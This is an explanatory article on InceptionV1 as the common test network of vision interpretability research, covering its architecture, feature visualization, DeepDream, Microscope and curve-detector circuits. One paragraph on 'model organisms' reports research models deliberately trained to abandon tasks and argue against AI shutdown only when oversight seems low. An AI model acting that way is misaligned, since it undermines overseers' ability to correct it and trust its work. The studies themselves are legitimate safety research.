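# InceptionV1 as the Shared Test Network of Early Vision Interpretability

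## The network and the terms used to describe its insides

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet, and the network won that year's ImageNet challenge, a public contest in image recognition. A training procedure adjusted its several million numbers until its answers were mostly right, without anyone writing rules for telling the categories apart. The numbers come with no description of what they compute, and interpretability is the field that tries to work that out. Between 2015 and 2021 one group of researchers did much of that work on InceptionV1, partly because it was accurate but small enough for a few people to go through piece by piece.

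### Convolutions, neurons and the ReLU

An image enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue. A convolution turns that grid into a new one using a filter, a small block of weights. In the first layer, a filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours, so it has 147 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The output is a map with high numbers wherever the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

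The first layer has 64 filters and so produces 64 maps, called channels. Interpretability researchers usually call a whole channel one neuron, since the same weights apply at every position on it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes the two, using "neuron" for a channel at a single position. A neuron's name combines its layer and channel number, so 3b:379 is channel 379 of the layer mixed3b.

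One more step follows each sum. The network adds a constant, the bias, and then replaces any negative result with zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a neuron *out* at position (x, y), the full calculation is

activation(x, y, out) = max(0, bias + Σ weight[i, j, in] · activation(x+i, y+j, in)),

where the sum runs over the positions i, j under the filter and over every channel *in* of the layer before. The ReLU looks trivial, but without it a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

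Filters in later layers operate on the maps of earlier layers rather than on pixels, so each position in a later layer depends on a wider patch of the original image, called its receptive field. Calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths in the 2014 paper, the receptive field is at most 7 pixels across in the first layer, then 11, 19, 59 and 91 in the next four. A neuron in the fifth layer can therefore respond to a fair-sized curve, while one in the first layer covers little more than an edge or a patch of colour.

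### The layers in order

The circuits literature divides the network into three plain convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, and nine inception modules, mixed3a to mixed5b. The modules were the new part of the design. Each one passes its input through four parallel branches. The first applies 1×1 filters, which mix channels at a single position. Two others apply 3×3 and 5×5 filters, each after a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels. The fourth takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies 1×1 filters. The module concatenates the four outputs along the channel dimension and passes the result to the next module.

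| Layer | Grid | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pool | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (7×7 filters) | 112×112 | – | – | – | – | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | – | – | – | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | – | 192 | – | – | 192 |
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
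| mixed4c | 14×14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

Max pooling between some of the layers halves the width and height of the grid, so the maps shrink from 112 positions across to 7, while the number of neurons grows. After mixed5b, the network averages each of the 1,024 maps down to a single number, and a last layer of weights turns those numbers into a score for each category. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers, made up of three convolutions before the inception modules, two for each of the nine modules, and the final layer.

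The first five layers, which the literature calls early vision, have 64 + 64 + 192 + 256 + 480 = 1,056 neurons. All twelve layers have 5,808, or 7,280 including the channels inside the branches. The online journal Distill, which in 2020 began a series of articles analyzing the network, put the total at around 10,000, more than the layer sizes support. By any of these counts, early vision is less than a fifth of the network.

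Szegedy and colleagues based the branches partly on a theoretical result suggesting that a good network should connect each unit to only a few others, in clusters of units that tend to be active together. Computers handle such sparse patterns badly, so the module approximates them with dense filters of several sizes, with many small filters for clusters in one spot and fewer large ones for clusters that spread out. They wrote that it was "still questionable" whether the design's quality came from these principles.

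During training, the network also had two small extra classifiers, attached to mixed4a and mixed4d, which were meant to strengthen the error signal reaching the early layers and which Google's team discarded afterwards. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) later reported that removing the lower one did not harm the finished network, and that the original reason for adding them was most likely wrong.

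On the ImageNet test, an error means that the true category is not among the network's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error of 6.67%, against 7.32% for the runner-up and 16.4% for the winner two years earlier. That entry averaged the predictions of seven trained models, each applied to 144 crops of every image. A single model using one crop had an error of 10.07%. Interpretability researchers studied a single model, so the higher figure better describes the network they worked with.

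Sources disagree on InceptionV1's parameter count. The 2014 paper says only that the network used 12 times fewer parameters than AlexNet, the 2012 winner. The 2015 follow-up gives 5 million for InceptionV1 and 60 million for AlexNet. But the parameter column in the 2014 paper's table adds up to about 6.8 million, or just under 7 million if "K" means 1,024, as the individual rows suggest. A 2018 survey, *The History Began from AlexNet*, also gives 7 million. That seems the better figure, and it means InceptionV1 has about 9 times fewer parameters than AlexNet rather than 12.

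### The bottleneck and the expanded weights

The 1×1 layer in front of a larger filter is a bottleneck, and it exists to save arithmetic. Take the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Its input is the 256 channels of mixed3a, and its output is 96 neurons. Without a bottleneck, each of those 96 neurons would need a 5×5 weight grid for every one of the 256 input channels:

5 × 5 × 256 × 96 = 614,400 weights.

The actual branch first squeezes 256 channels to 32 and only then applies the 5×5 filters:

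(1 × 1 × 256 × 32) + (5 × 5 × 32 × 96) = 8,192 + 76,800 = 84,992 weights.

The bottleneck reduces the number of weights in the branch to about a seventh. The layer sizes come from the 2014 table, and counting all four branches the same way gives 388,736 parameters with biases, close to the 380K listed for the module. Each weight is used in one multiplication at each of the 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so computation shrinks in the same proportion. The branch needs about 67 million multiplications with the bottleneck and would need about 482 million without it, roughly a third of the 1.5 billion that the designers allowed for the entire network.

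For anyone trying to read the weights, though, the bottleneck is a nuisance. The weights that say how mixed3a feeds mixed3b do not exist as one table; they lie in two, with 32 crowded intermediate channels in between. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, note that such channels often mix several unrelated signals, because so much has to fit into so few of them. The usual remedy is to multiply the two tables together:

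expanded[i, j, in, out] = Σ bottleneck[in, k] · filter[i, j, k, out], summed over the 32 channels k.

The products are the expanded weights. Each pair of neurons, one in mixed3a and one in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, has a 5×5 grid of them. A positive entry means that the earlier neuron's activity at that position excites the later neuron, and a negative entry means that the activity inhibits it. The grids again contain 614,400 entries in total, but these all derive from 84,992 numbers, and all 96 neurons receive input from mixed3a through the same 32 mixtures of its channels.

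The multiplication ignores the ReLU that follows every convolution in the 2014 design, including the bottleneck. If the sum at one bottleneck channel is −3, the ReLU in the real network turns it into 0, so the 5×5 filter receives nothing from that channel, but the expanded weights pass the −3 through. Expanded weights therefore describe the branch exactly only where the bottleneck sums are positive, and approximately elsewhere.

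One can extend the product across several full layers, but the approximation can then fail badly. Voss and colleagues give the example of 3b:345, a boundary detector that responds where fine texture gives way to smooth blur, whichever side the texture is on. It gets its input from neurons in mixed3a, some of which prefer texture on one side and some on the other. The neuron conv2d2:89, one layer earlier, has strong weights to these intermediate neurons, positive to some and negative to others at the same position. In the expanded weights from conv2d2:89 to 3b:345, the two contributions nearly cancel, so fine texture appears to hardly matter to the boundary detector. In the running network they do not cancel, because the ReLU outputs zero for an inhibited neuron, not a negative value that would offset the others.

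### Features, circuits and the pictures that stand for them

The weights between neurons are hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons respond to. The most direct evidence comes from dataset examples, which are the photographs, or crops of photographs, from a large set that activate a given neuron most strongly. This evidence can be ambiguous because things in photographs occur together. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs, to grass or to the texture of fur.

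Feature visualization shows what activates a neuron without using photographs. Researchers start from random noise, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation of the neuron's whole channel, summed over its positions, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise, because some fine pixel patterns that never occur in photographs activate neurons very strongly, and the network's strided convolutions and pooling introduce such patterns into the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who used 2,560 steps per image, addressed this by slightly jittering, rotating and rescaling the image at every step, so that only patterns robust to small movements survive, and by adjusting the image's spatial frequencies instead of individual pixels.

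Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence, while dataset examples give only correlations. But a single optimized image can also mislead. The plain visualization of 4a:143 suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the optimization produce several different images, some had no eyes. The dataset examples also included a spoon, because the neuron responds to the texture of dog fur and the spoon's colour and texture resembled it. Optimized images are therefore most useful when combined with dataset examples.

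*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses "feature" to mean a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A single neuron sometimes represents a feature, but the paper generally treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Neurons in one layer that detect variants of the same thing form a family, such as the curve detectors, which each cover a different orientation. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a simple example, a car detector in mixed4c has positive weights for window features in the upper part of its field and for wheel features in the lower part. Claims about circuits can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

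Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Olah and colleagues call them polysemantic. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualizations show both whiskers and shiny bonnets rather than some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to analyze because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be told apart from the weight alone. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

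### Two senses of "model organism"

Biologists have long focused on a few species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse. Ankeny and Leonelli define model organisms as non-human species that are easy to breed and keep in large numbers in the laboratory, and that researchers study extensively in the hope that the findings will apply to other organisms. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* quotes this definition as uncontroversial. Convenience and accumulated know-how matter a good deal when labs choose a species. A lab takes up the fly because other labs already have the stocks, databases and techniques.

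InceptionV1 fits much of this description. Olah and colleagues suggested studying neural networks empirically, much as biologists study organisms. The analogy is weakest where biologists justify generalizing. According to *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review for biologists, evolution makes it plausible in advance that a result in one species will carry over to another. Neural networks have no common ancestor. If two of them develop the same detectors, the cause must be similar training images, tasks or architectures, and nobody can assume without checking that two networks will share detectors. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that they would, a claim they called universality, but described the claim as speculative and their evidence for it as anecdotal.

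AI safety researchers now also use "model organism" to mean a model deliberately trained to misbehave. A 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, proposed building "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that might make advanced AI dangerous, in order to study their causes and try out remedies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes five such models, all versions of one language model. One abandons a list of tasks partway through and another argues against shutting AI systems down, in each case only when the prompt suggests that oversight is low. Each has a well-behaved control trained on the same user prompts. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to misbehave, so the phrase fits it only in the biologists' sense.

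## How InceptionV1 became the common object of study, 2015 to 2021

### From DeepDream to a shared library

The study of InceptionV1's insides began at Google, which had built the network. In a June blog post, *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) kept a trained classifier's weights fixed and changed the image instead. This was an early form of feature visualization that targeted the score for a whole category, such as bananas, rather than a neuron's activation. The results were poor unless they also kept the image statistically similar to photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to match. The images generated for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached, which suggested that the network had learned the arm as part of the category, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one.

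The better-known version took a photograph and a layer of the network, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to, with no target category. It did this by increasing the sum of the squared activations in the layer, Σ a². The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron with activation 10 had ten times as much weight in each change to the image as one with activation 1. A cloud that weakly activated some bird detectors therefore became more birdlike at each step, and then activated them more strongly. Lower layers produced strokes and ornaments, while higher layers produced whole animals, since the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka named the technique after the Inception architecture. They also ran it on a second copy of the network, which an MIT laboratory had trained on photographs of places.

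Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code as *DeepDream*, a notebook that ran on Caffe, a neural network library of the time. Anyone could supply a picture, choose a layer, and plug in a different trained network. In 2016 Mordvintsev wrote a second notebook for TensorFlow, Google's own library, and a GitHub user, izgzhen (2018), later reposted it as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. The notebook first downloads a trained InceptionV1. Mordvintsev warned that results could differ from the Caffe version because the two copies of the network had been trained independently. The circuits literature uses the layer names in the downloaded file, such as mixed4c.

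The TensorFlow notebook mostly visualizes single channels. It maximizes a channel's value before the ReLU, because a channel with a negative sum would otherwise output zero and leave no gradient to follow. It also splits the gradient into five bands, from coarse detail to fine, and rescales each to the same strength so that fine noise doesn't dominate the larger shapes. With that change, ten steps at each of three image sizes were enough to produce a smooth picture.

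*Feature Visualization* grew directly out of this code. Its contributions note credits Mordvintsev with the code behind every experiment, which he, Olah and Schubert refined into a library called Lucid. The rescaled gradient carried over too. Olah reinterpreted it as gradient descent in a different coordinate system, and this led to the method of adjusting an image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels. To get several different images of one neuron, the three borrowed an idea from style transfer, a technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. For each image they compute a table

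G[i, j] = Σ a(x, y, i) · a(x, y, j), summed over the positions x, y,

which is large where channels i and j are active in the same places. They then penalize the similarity between the tables of every pair of images, measured as the cosine of the angle between them. The penalty can cause artifacts of its own, such as stray eyes.

Schubert added *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which has pictures of all the channels in the nine inception modules (5,488 neurons, going by the layer sizes). Its comments are a first rough map of the network. Layers 3a and 3b contain local textures. Object parts begin to appear in 4a, and 4c has detectors for wheels, palm trees and dogs on leads. Polysemantic neurons appear from 4d onwards, although a few of the mixtures make visual sense, like the 4e neuron that responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. The pictures for 5b are "mostly nonsensical collages".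 The appendix recommends 4c as the most rewarding layer to explore first.

In March 2018 the group connected these pictures to the network's decisions. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) announced a Distill article of the same name. A report that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is useless even to an expert, but replacing the neuron's number with its picture lets a reader see that a floppy-ear detector fired. The article's interface also showed how much this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Google released Lucid with the article, along with notebooks that reproduced its images in a web browser with nothing to install.

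Lucid's introductory tutorial loads InceptionV1 and works through the techniques on it, so a beginner following along would start on the same network as the experts. From version 0.3, Lucid also offered other networks, with 27 vision models available through one set of commands.

### The activation atlas

Pictures of single neurons give little idea of which neurons respond together to real photographs. The activation atlas, which OpenAI and Google released in 2019, was meant to show these combinations. To build one, researchers run many photographs through the network, a million in the published case, and record a layer's activations at one random position in each. For mixed4c, each record is a list of 512 numbers. An algorithm places the records on a flat map so that similar lists end up close together. The researchers then divide the map into a grid, average the records in each cell, and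 use feature visualization to draw an image that produces the average pattern. Neighbouring images tend to resemble each other. An atlas can also compare two categories. *OpenAI and Google release "activation atlases"* quotes an example in which the regions for frying pans contained squarer shapes and those for woks rounder, deeper ones.

Reducing 512 dimensions to two distorts distances, so cells far apart on the sheet may represent fairly similar activations. A cell's average can also be a pattern that no single photograph produced.

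### The move to weights

None of these methods explains how a neuron comes to respond to what it does. Olah began trying to work that out from the weights in 2018 and built tools to do so. Goh then found the first of the recurring patterns that the group called motifs, Cammarata traced larger circuits and made the detailed study of curve detectors, and Schubert analyzed high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of their receptive field has fine texture and the other is smooth. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote talk in 2019. By March 2020, when *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread in Distill, all six of its contributors worked at OpenAI. Olah had moved there from Google and continued to study the same network. Olah and colleagues wrote that all their work on InceptionV1 was indebted to Mordvintsev.

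The thread was an experiment in publishing as well as in interpretability. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, along with commentary from experts in nearby fields. Discussion took place in a public Slack channel, where newcomers could also ask for a small project. The editors described the contents as early, exploratory work and said the format might turn out to be terrible.

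### Why this network

The group published few reasons for choosing InceptionV1. The thread's introduction calls it a classic vision model with around 10,000 neurons, "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that they would take their examples from InceptionV1 "for now" and that they believed their claims held generally, but they did not explain why they had started with that network.

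The stated reason explains why a group could hope to finish the job, but not why it would choose InceptionV1 over other networks. AlexNet has 1,376 channels in its convolutional layers and 8,192 units in two fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole image, for a total of 9,568 neurons. VGG16, a version of the network that came second in the 2014 contest, has 12,416 by the same count. If 10,000 neurons is manageable, AlexNet was manageable too. InceptionV1's actual count of 5,808 to 7,280 is lower than either, but still comparable.

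The other reasons are inferences. By the end of 2017, InceptionV1 had trained weights, working code and a picture of every channel in its modules available, and researchers would have had to rebuild some of this for another network. They also knew many of its neurons by then, and that knowledge is hard to transfer to a network with different neurons. It probably helped that the first of these researchers worked at Google, though nobody seems to have recorded this as a reason.

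InceptionV1's small number of weights may also help explain why the group kept using it. The network has about 7 million parameters. In AlexNet, the weight matrix between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one has 6 × 6 × 256 × 4,096 = 37.7 million entries, more than half of that network's parameters, and InceptionV1 has no layer of this kind. This would matter to someone who planned to read the weights, but Olah only started doing so in 2018, three years after DeepDream, so it can't explain why the group first chose the network.

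Researchers in this line of work used other networks mainly for comparison. Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook linked to galleries of channel pictures for both VGG16 and InceptionV1, but its code loaded only InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1, as evidence for universality. Elsewhere, several earlier papers on feature visualization used AlexNet or close variants, and VGG became the usual network for style transfer.

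The comparisons mattered because the value of studying one network depends on universality. Olah and colleagues argued that if every species had cells with entirely different parts, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and would limit themselves to a few important species. Likewise, if networks share few features, researchers should concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance". InceptionV1 was not important in that sense by 2020, so the case for spending thousands of hours on it rested on the hope that other networks would resemble it, or at least that the methods would carry over.

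### A catalogue of 1,056 neurons

Olah had set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1. The thread's second article came out of that project and sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into named groups. The 2017 appendix had directed readers to the middle of the network, where the pictures are most entertaining, but the group now started at the input end, where circuits are only a few layers deep and there are fewer kinds of neuron to learn.

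For each neuron, the researchers considered its feature visualization, its dataset examples, the weights that build it from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. They treated the feature visualization as something like a variable name in a program, a label that is easier to remember than a number but is not meant to describe everything the neuron does. Readers can click on a neuron to see its weights to the 50 neurons it is most strongly connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next, which gives some protection against cherry-picked circuits. The neuron groups are also available as data files, one per layer.

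| Layer | Neurons | Some of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (striped patterns that respond to edges at one angle), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor detectors, less position-dependent colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, high-low frequency, black and white, small circles, triangles |
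| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, spirals and other curved shapes, fur partings, eyes, small heads |

Some of the groups include a short explanation of how the weights produce them. A Gabor filter in conv2d0 responds only if an edge is in the right place and its dark side is on the correct side, and most such filters have a partner with the opposite signs. A complex Gabor detector in conv2d1 has positive weights to both partners and to other filters at similar angles. It therefore responds to an edge at that angle whichever side is darker, and over a wider range of positions. These neurons resemble the complex cells that neuroscientists found in the visual cortex.

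Nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour switches them off. Each of these neurons roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...). Detecting greyscale photographs may help the network recognize categories whose pictures are often in black and white.

Boundary detectors in mixed3b, such as 3b:345, combine several cues, including changes in colour and texture. The most important cue may come from the high-low frequency detectors in the previous layer. The group suggested thinking of the boundary detectors as the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, arguing that training only creates early features that later ones can use. This plausibly explains why the earlier neurons exist, but reading the finished weights can't confirm it, because they don't record the order in which training produced them.

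The group acknowledged that they had written whole articles about some neurons in the catalogue but had given many others only a few minutes of attention. Many neurons in mixed3b had no simple description, because they seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to much else. The group also left open whether the families reflect real clusters of features or just a convenient taxonomy. They suspected that some families were "real", but described many others as categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in. They compared their work to the story of Mendeleev arranging cards with the chemical elements before any theory could justify the arrangement.

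Sorting by hand had an advantage over the automatic labelling available at the time. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, labels a neuron with the concept whose regions in annotated photographs best match the neuron's activity. It matched neuron 3b:372 with cats, but the group concluded after closer study that the neuron detects whiskers pointing left. The automatic label reflected a correlation, and correlations of this kind also make dataset examples ambiguous. The method labelled several other neurons in that layer with objects that neurons so early in the network could hardly recognize.

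### Neurons with addresses

Because everyone used the same network, a claim about a neuron could identify it by layer and number. In April 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures of every neuron in the significant layers of several vision networks, each with its own link. The launch post gives the example of a researcher who claims that 4c:447 is a car detector that combines a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. Anyone can open the three pages and check whether the pictures fit the claim. The pictures alone can't show whether the weights combine the neurons this way, but they make a bad claim much easier to spot.

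OpenAI's Microscope post calls the networks "model organisms" and compares the project to biologists' focus on a few species. It gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. OpenAI picked networks that interpretability researchers already studied often, so Microscope reinforced existing habits more than it created new ones.

The site's pictures came from Lucid, and any researcher with the skill and patience could have made them. But drawing all the neurons of a network could take hundreds of GPU hours, and OpenAI wanted people without such resources to be able to take part. OpenAI estimated that the site cut the time needed to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, and credited this speed with unexpected discoveries, including the high-low frequency detectors. Links to the site also showed which network a claim referred to. OpenAI's team joked about having to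 ask which of "the five versions of InceptionV1" someone meant. Each training run orders its channels differently, so a neuron's number in one version doesn't identify the same neuron in another.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that OpenAI said on the website that the main value was in "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing networks over the long term. OpenAI hoped that neuroscientists would use them too. Some of the press was more interested in how the images looked. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) presented the dazzling images as the real selling point, much as they had been for DeepDream.

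### How concentrated the work was

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough measure of how much study focused on InceptionV1. Its review of earlier research that used feature visualization to study particular networks cites nine works on InceptionV1 and three on all other networks combined.

The ratio overstates how many people had independently settled on InceptionV1. Judging by where the nine works fall in the paper's alphabetical reference list, they are very probably the nine articles of the Circuits thread, which had nine contributors. The count therefore mostly reflects how much one group published. It also comes from one paragraph of related work in one paper and covers only studies that used feature visualization, so it leaves out interpretability research on other networks with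 other methods.

The group's influence is clearer from its critics' choice of network. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether feature visualizations help people predict how a neuron will respond. They followed the 2017 article in using InceptionV1, and took neurons from nine of its layers. This was a reasonable choice, since the fairest test of a method is on the network for which its inventors developed it. But because the claims and the first careful tests of them concerned the same network, they did not show whether the method works better or worse on others.

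### How the work stopped

The thread's last two articles appeared in April 2021. One covered how neurons become sorted between the branches of a layer, and the other covered a banded pattern in the weights of the final layer. Both were about how a network's architecture affects its features, a question nobody can answer by looking at a single network.

By then OpenAI's researchers had already applied the neuron-by-neuron approach to a newer model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Some of its neurons responded to many different categories. According to Fortune (2021), CLIP could identify photographs of San Francisco, and often the neighbourhood, but the team did not find the neurons they expected for San Francisco, California or even "city". They believed the information was there in "a more exotic way". Examining neurons one at a time would miss information stored like that,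 in CLIP or in InceptionV1.

In July 2021 Distill's volunteer editors announced a hiatus, citing burnout as one of the reasons. The thread's front page still has a notice that more articles are coming. Olah had already left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, an AI company whose main product would be a language model. Other members of the old group, including Goh, stayed at OpenAI. In December 2021 Olah and his new colleagues published a circuit analysis of language models with at most two layers. The change of subject fits the reasoning in *Zoom In*, since language models were fast becoming the models of societal importance, but the new employer and the loss of the journal are probably enough to explain it.

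The shared tools outlasted the project for a while. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists Lucid as archived, with its last code change in February 2023. Google's *deepdream*, the repository with the original 2015 notebook, became read-only in December 2023. InceptionV1's weights remained in circulation, and researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for features in the model that the catalogue of single neurons had left out.

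## Curve detectors, from behaviour to weights to a hand-built copy

The group explained ten neurons in mixed3b more fully than any other part of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. A circle of that size is about 120 pixels across, but a mixed3b neuron takes input from a region at most 91 pixels wide, so each one responds to an arc rather than a whole circle. The group expected the study to take a week, but it took months.

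The researchers chose curves because of a dispute about what neurons detect. Most people in the field accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but many doubted that later neurons detect ears or cars, and suspected that these neurons respond to textures that happen to accompany such objects. Curves are more complex than edges but simpler than ears or cars. They are also easy to draw, so a researcher can vary one property at a time, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

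Few other neurons received this much attention. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision.

The group claimed that curves cause the ten neurons to fire, that many kinds of curve do so, that nothing else does to any important degree, and that the ten together cover every orientation. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because no finite collection of images can rule out a stimulus that nobody tried. The fourth claim turned out to be only roughly true.

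### The seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. The first four concern what the neurons respond to, and the last three concern the weights. None is specific to curves, and the group thought all seven would also work for high-low frequency detectors.

| Argument | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization: images optimized to activate the neurons reliably contain curves | Curves cause the firing | Behaviour at ordinary activations |
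| Dataset examples: the photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at its orientation | The neurons respond to curves in real images too | Whether something that accompanies curves is the real cause |
| Synthetic examples: drawn curves activate the neurons at the expected orientations | The shape alone is enough | Any stimulus that nobody thought to draw |
| Joint tuning: as a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | The neurons detect rotated versions of one thing | What that thing is |
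| Feature implementation: the incoming weights form a recognizable method for detecting curves | There is a mechanism, with no visible sign of a second cause | Many small weights that the group could not explain |
| Feature use: neurons for circles, spirals and 3D shapes take input from the curve neurons in the expected way | Later layers use the neurons as curve detectors | Other uses of the same signal |
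| Handwritten circuit: weights set by hand reproduce much of the behaviour | The proposed method is sufficient | Whether the trained weights also do something else |

Some of the arguments make up for the weaknesses of others. An optimized image is an extreme case, and a neuron could respond to something different at the moderate activations that photographs produce, so the dataset examples serve as a check. Olah and colleagues concluded that any other stimulus that activates the neurons must be rare or have a weaker effect. They believed the evidence met the standard neuroscientists use for similar claims about biological neurons.

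### One neuron on 800 photographs

The group's most detailed work on photographs used a single neuron, 3b:379, because part of the work was manual. Across the ImageNet images, the neuron's value before the ReLU averages about −200, so it is usually far from firing. It fires in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

When the group sorted randomly sampled images by activation, the images with the strongest activations contained curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Images with weak positive activations had curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise defective. Images with activations near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The most negative activations came from curves rotated even further. One would expect this graded response from a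 curve detector, and it would be harder to explain if the neuron detected some object that often has curved edges.

Many of the top images were clocks, though, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. To check, the group looked at which part of each image caused the activation. The sum before the ReLU is a weighted sum over the neurons of mixed3a, so it splits into one contribution per neuron and position:

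contribution[i, j, in] = weight[i, j, in] · activation[x+i, y+j, in].

The split is only approximate here, because the expanded weights ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck. The group took the absolute values of the contributions and used feature visualization to draw what in the photograph had excited or inhibited the neuron. The drawings showed curves, which is evidence against the clock explanation.

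Nick Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of 100 units of activation, since a random sample would have contained hardly any strong activations. He sorted the images into four groups: curves at the neuron's orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from it, and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but a good many images in the "no curve" group also activated the neuron. When the researchers visualised the contributions for these images, they found faint curves in many of them, so in these cases the neuron seems to have been better at finding curves than Cammarata was. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and could not always tell a subtle curve from an illusion.

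The group decided against a precision-recall curve because it would mostly have measured errors in the labels. Precision is the share of a detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of all real cases on which it fires. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million image crops contain a clear curve and the neuron fires strongly on every one. If the labeller mistakenly marks 1% of the other 999,900 as curves, the neuron appears to miss about 10,000 curves, and its measured recall is about 1% even though it made no mistakes. In the actual data, most of the images labelled as curves did fall where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, because images that produce little or no firing are so much more common.

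The group instead measured how much each label contributes to the neuron's average output:

share(label) = Σ a · p(a) · P(label | a) / Σ a · p(a),

where *a* is an activation, p(a) is its frequency over the whole dataset, and the last factor in the numerator is the fraction of images at that activation with the label. An activation of 1,000 that occurs once counts as much as an activation of 10 that occurs a hundred times. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output.

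The group called this a conservative measure, with some reason. InceptionV1 applies max pooling right after mixed3b, so where a strong activation lies next to weak ones, the next layer mostly receives the strong one. Still, the group attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and misfires, which is a lot to explain that way. The faint curves support that explanation for some of the images, but nobody knows how many. The figure also comes from one neuron and one labeller, who was testing his own hypothesis, though he couldn't see the activations.

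### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To test whether the ten neurons form a family, the group took photographs that strongly activate one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded all ten responses at each angle. Each neuron's tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another began to fire. The first neuron's drop alone would be weak evidence, because the photographs were chosen to activate it strongly and almost any change would lower its response. The neighbouring neuron's rise is more informative, because the photographs weren't chosen to activate that neuron.

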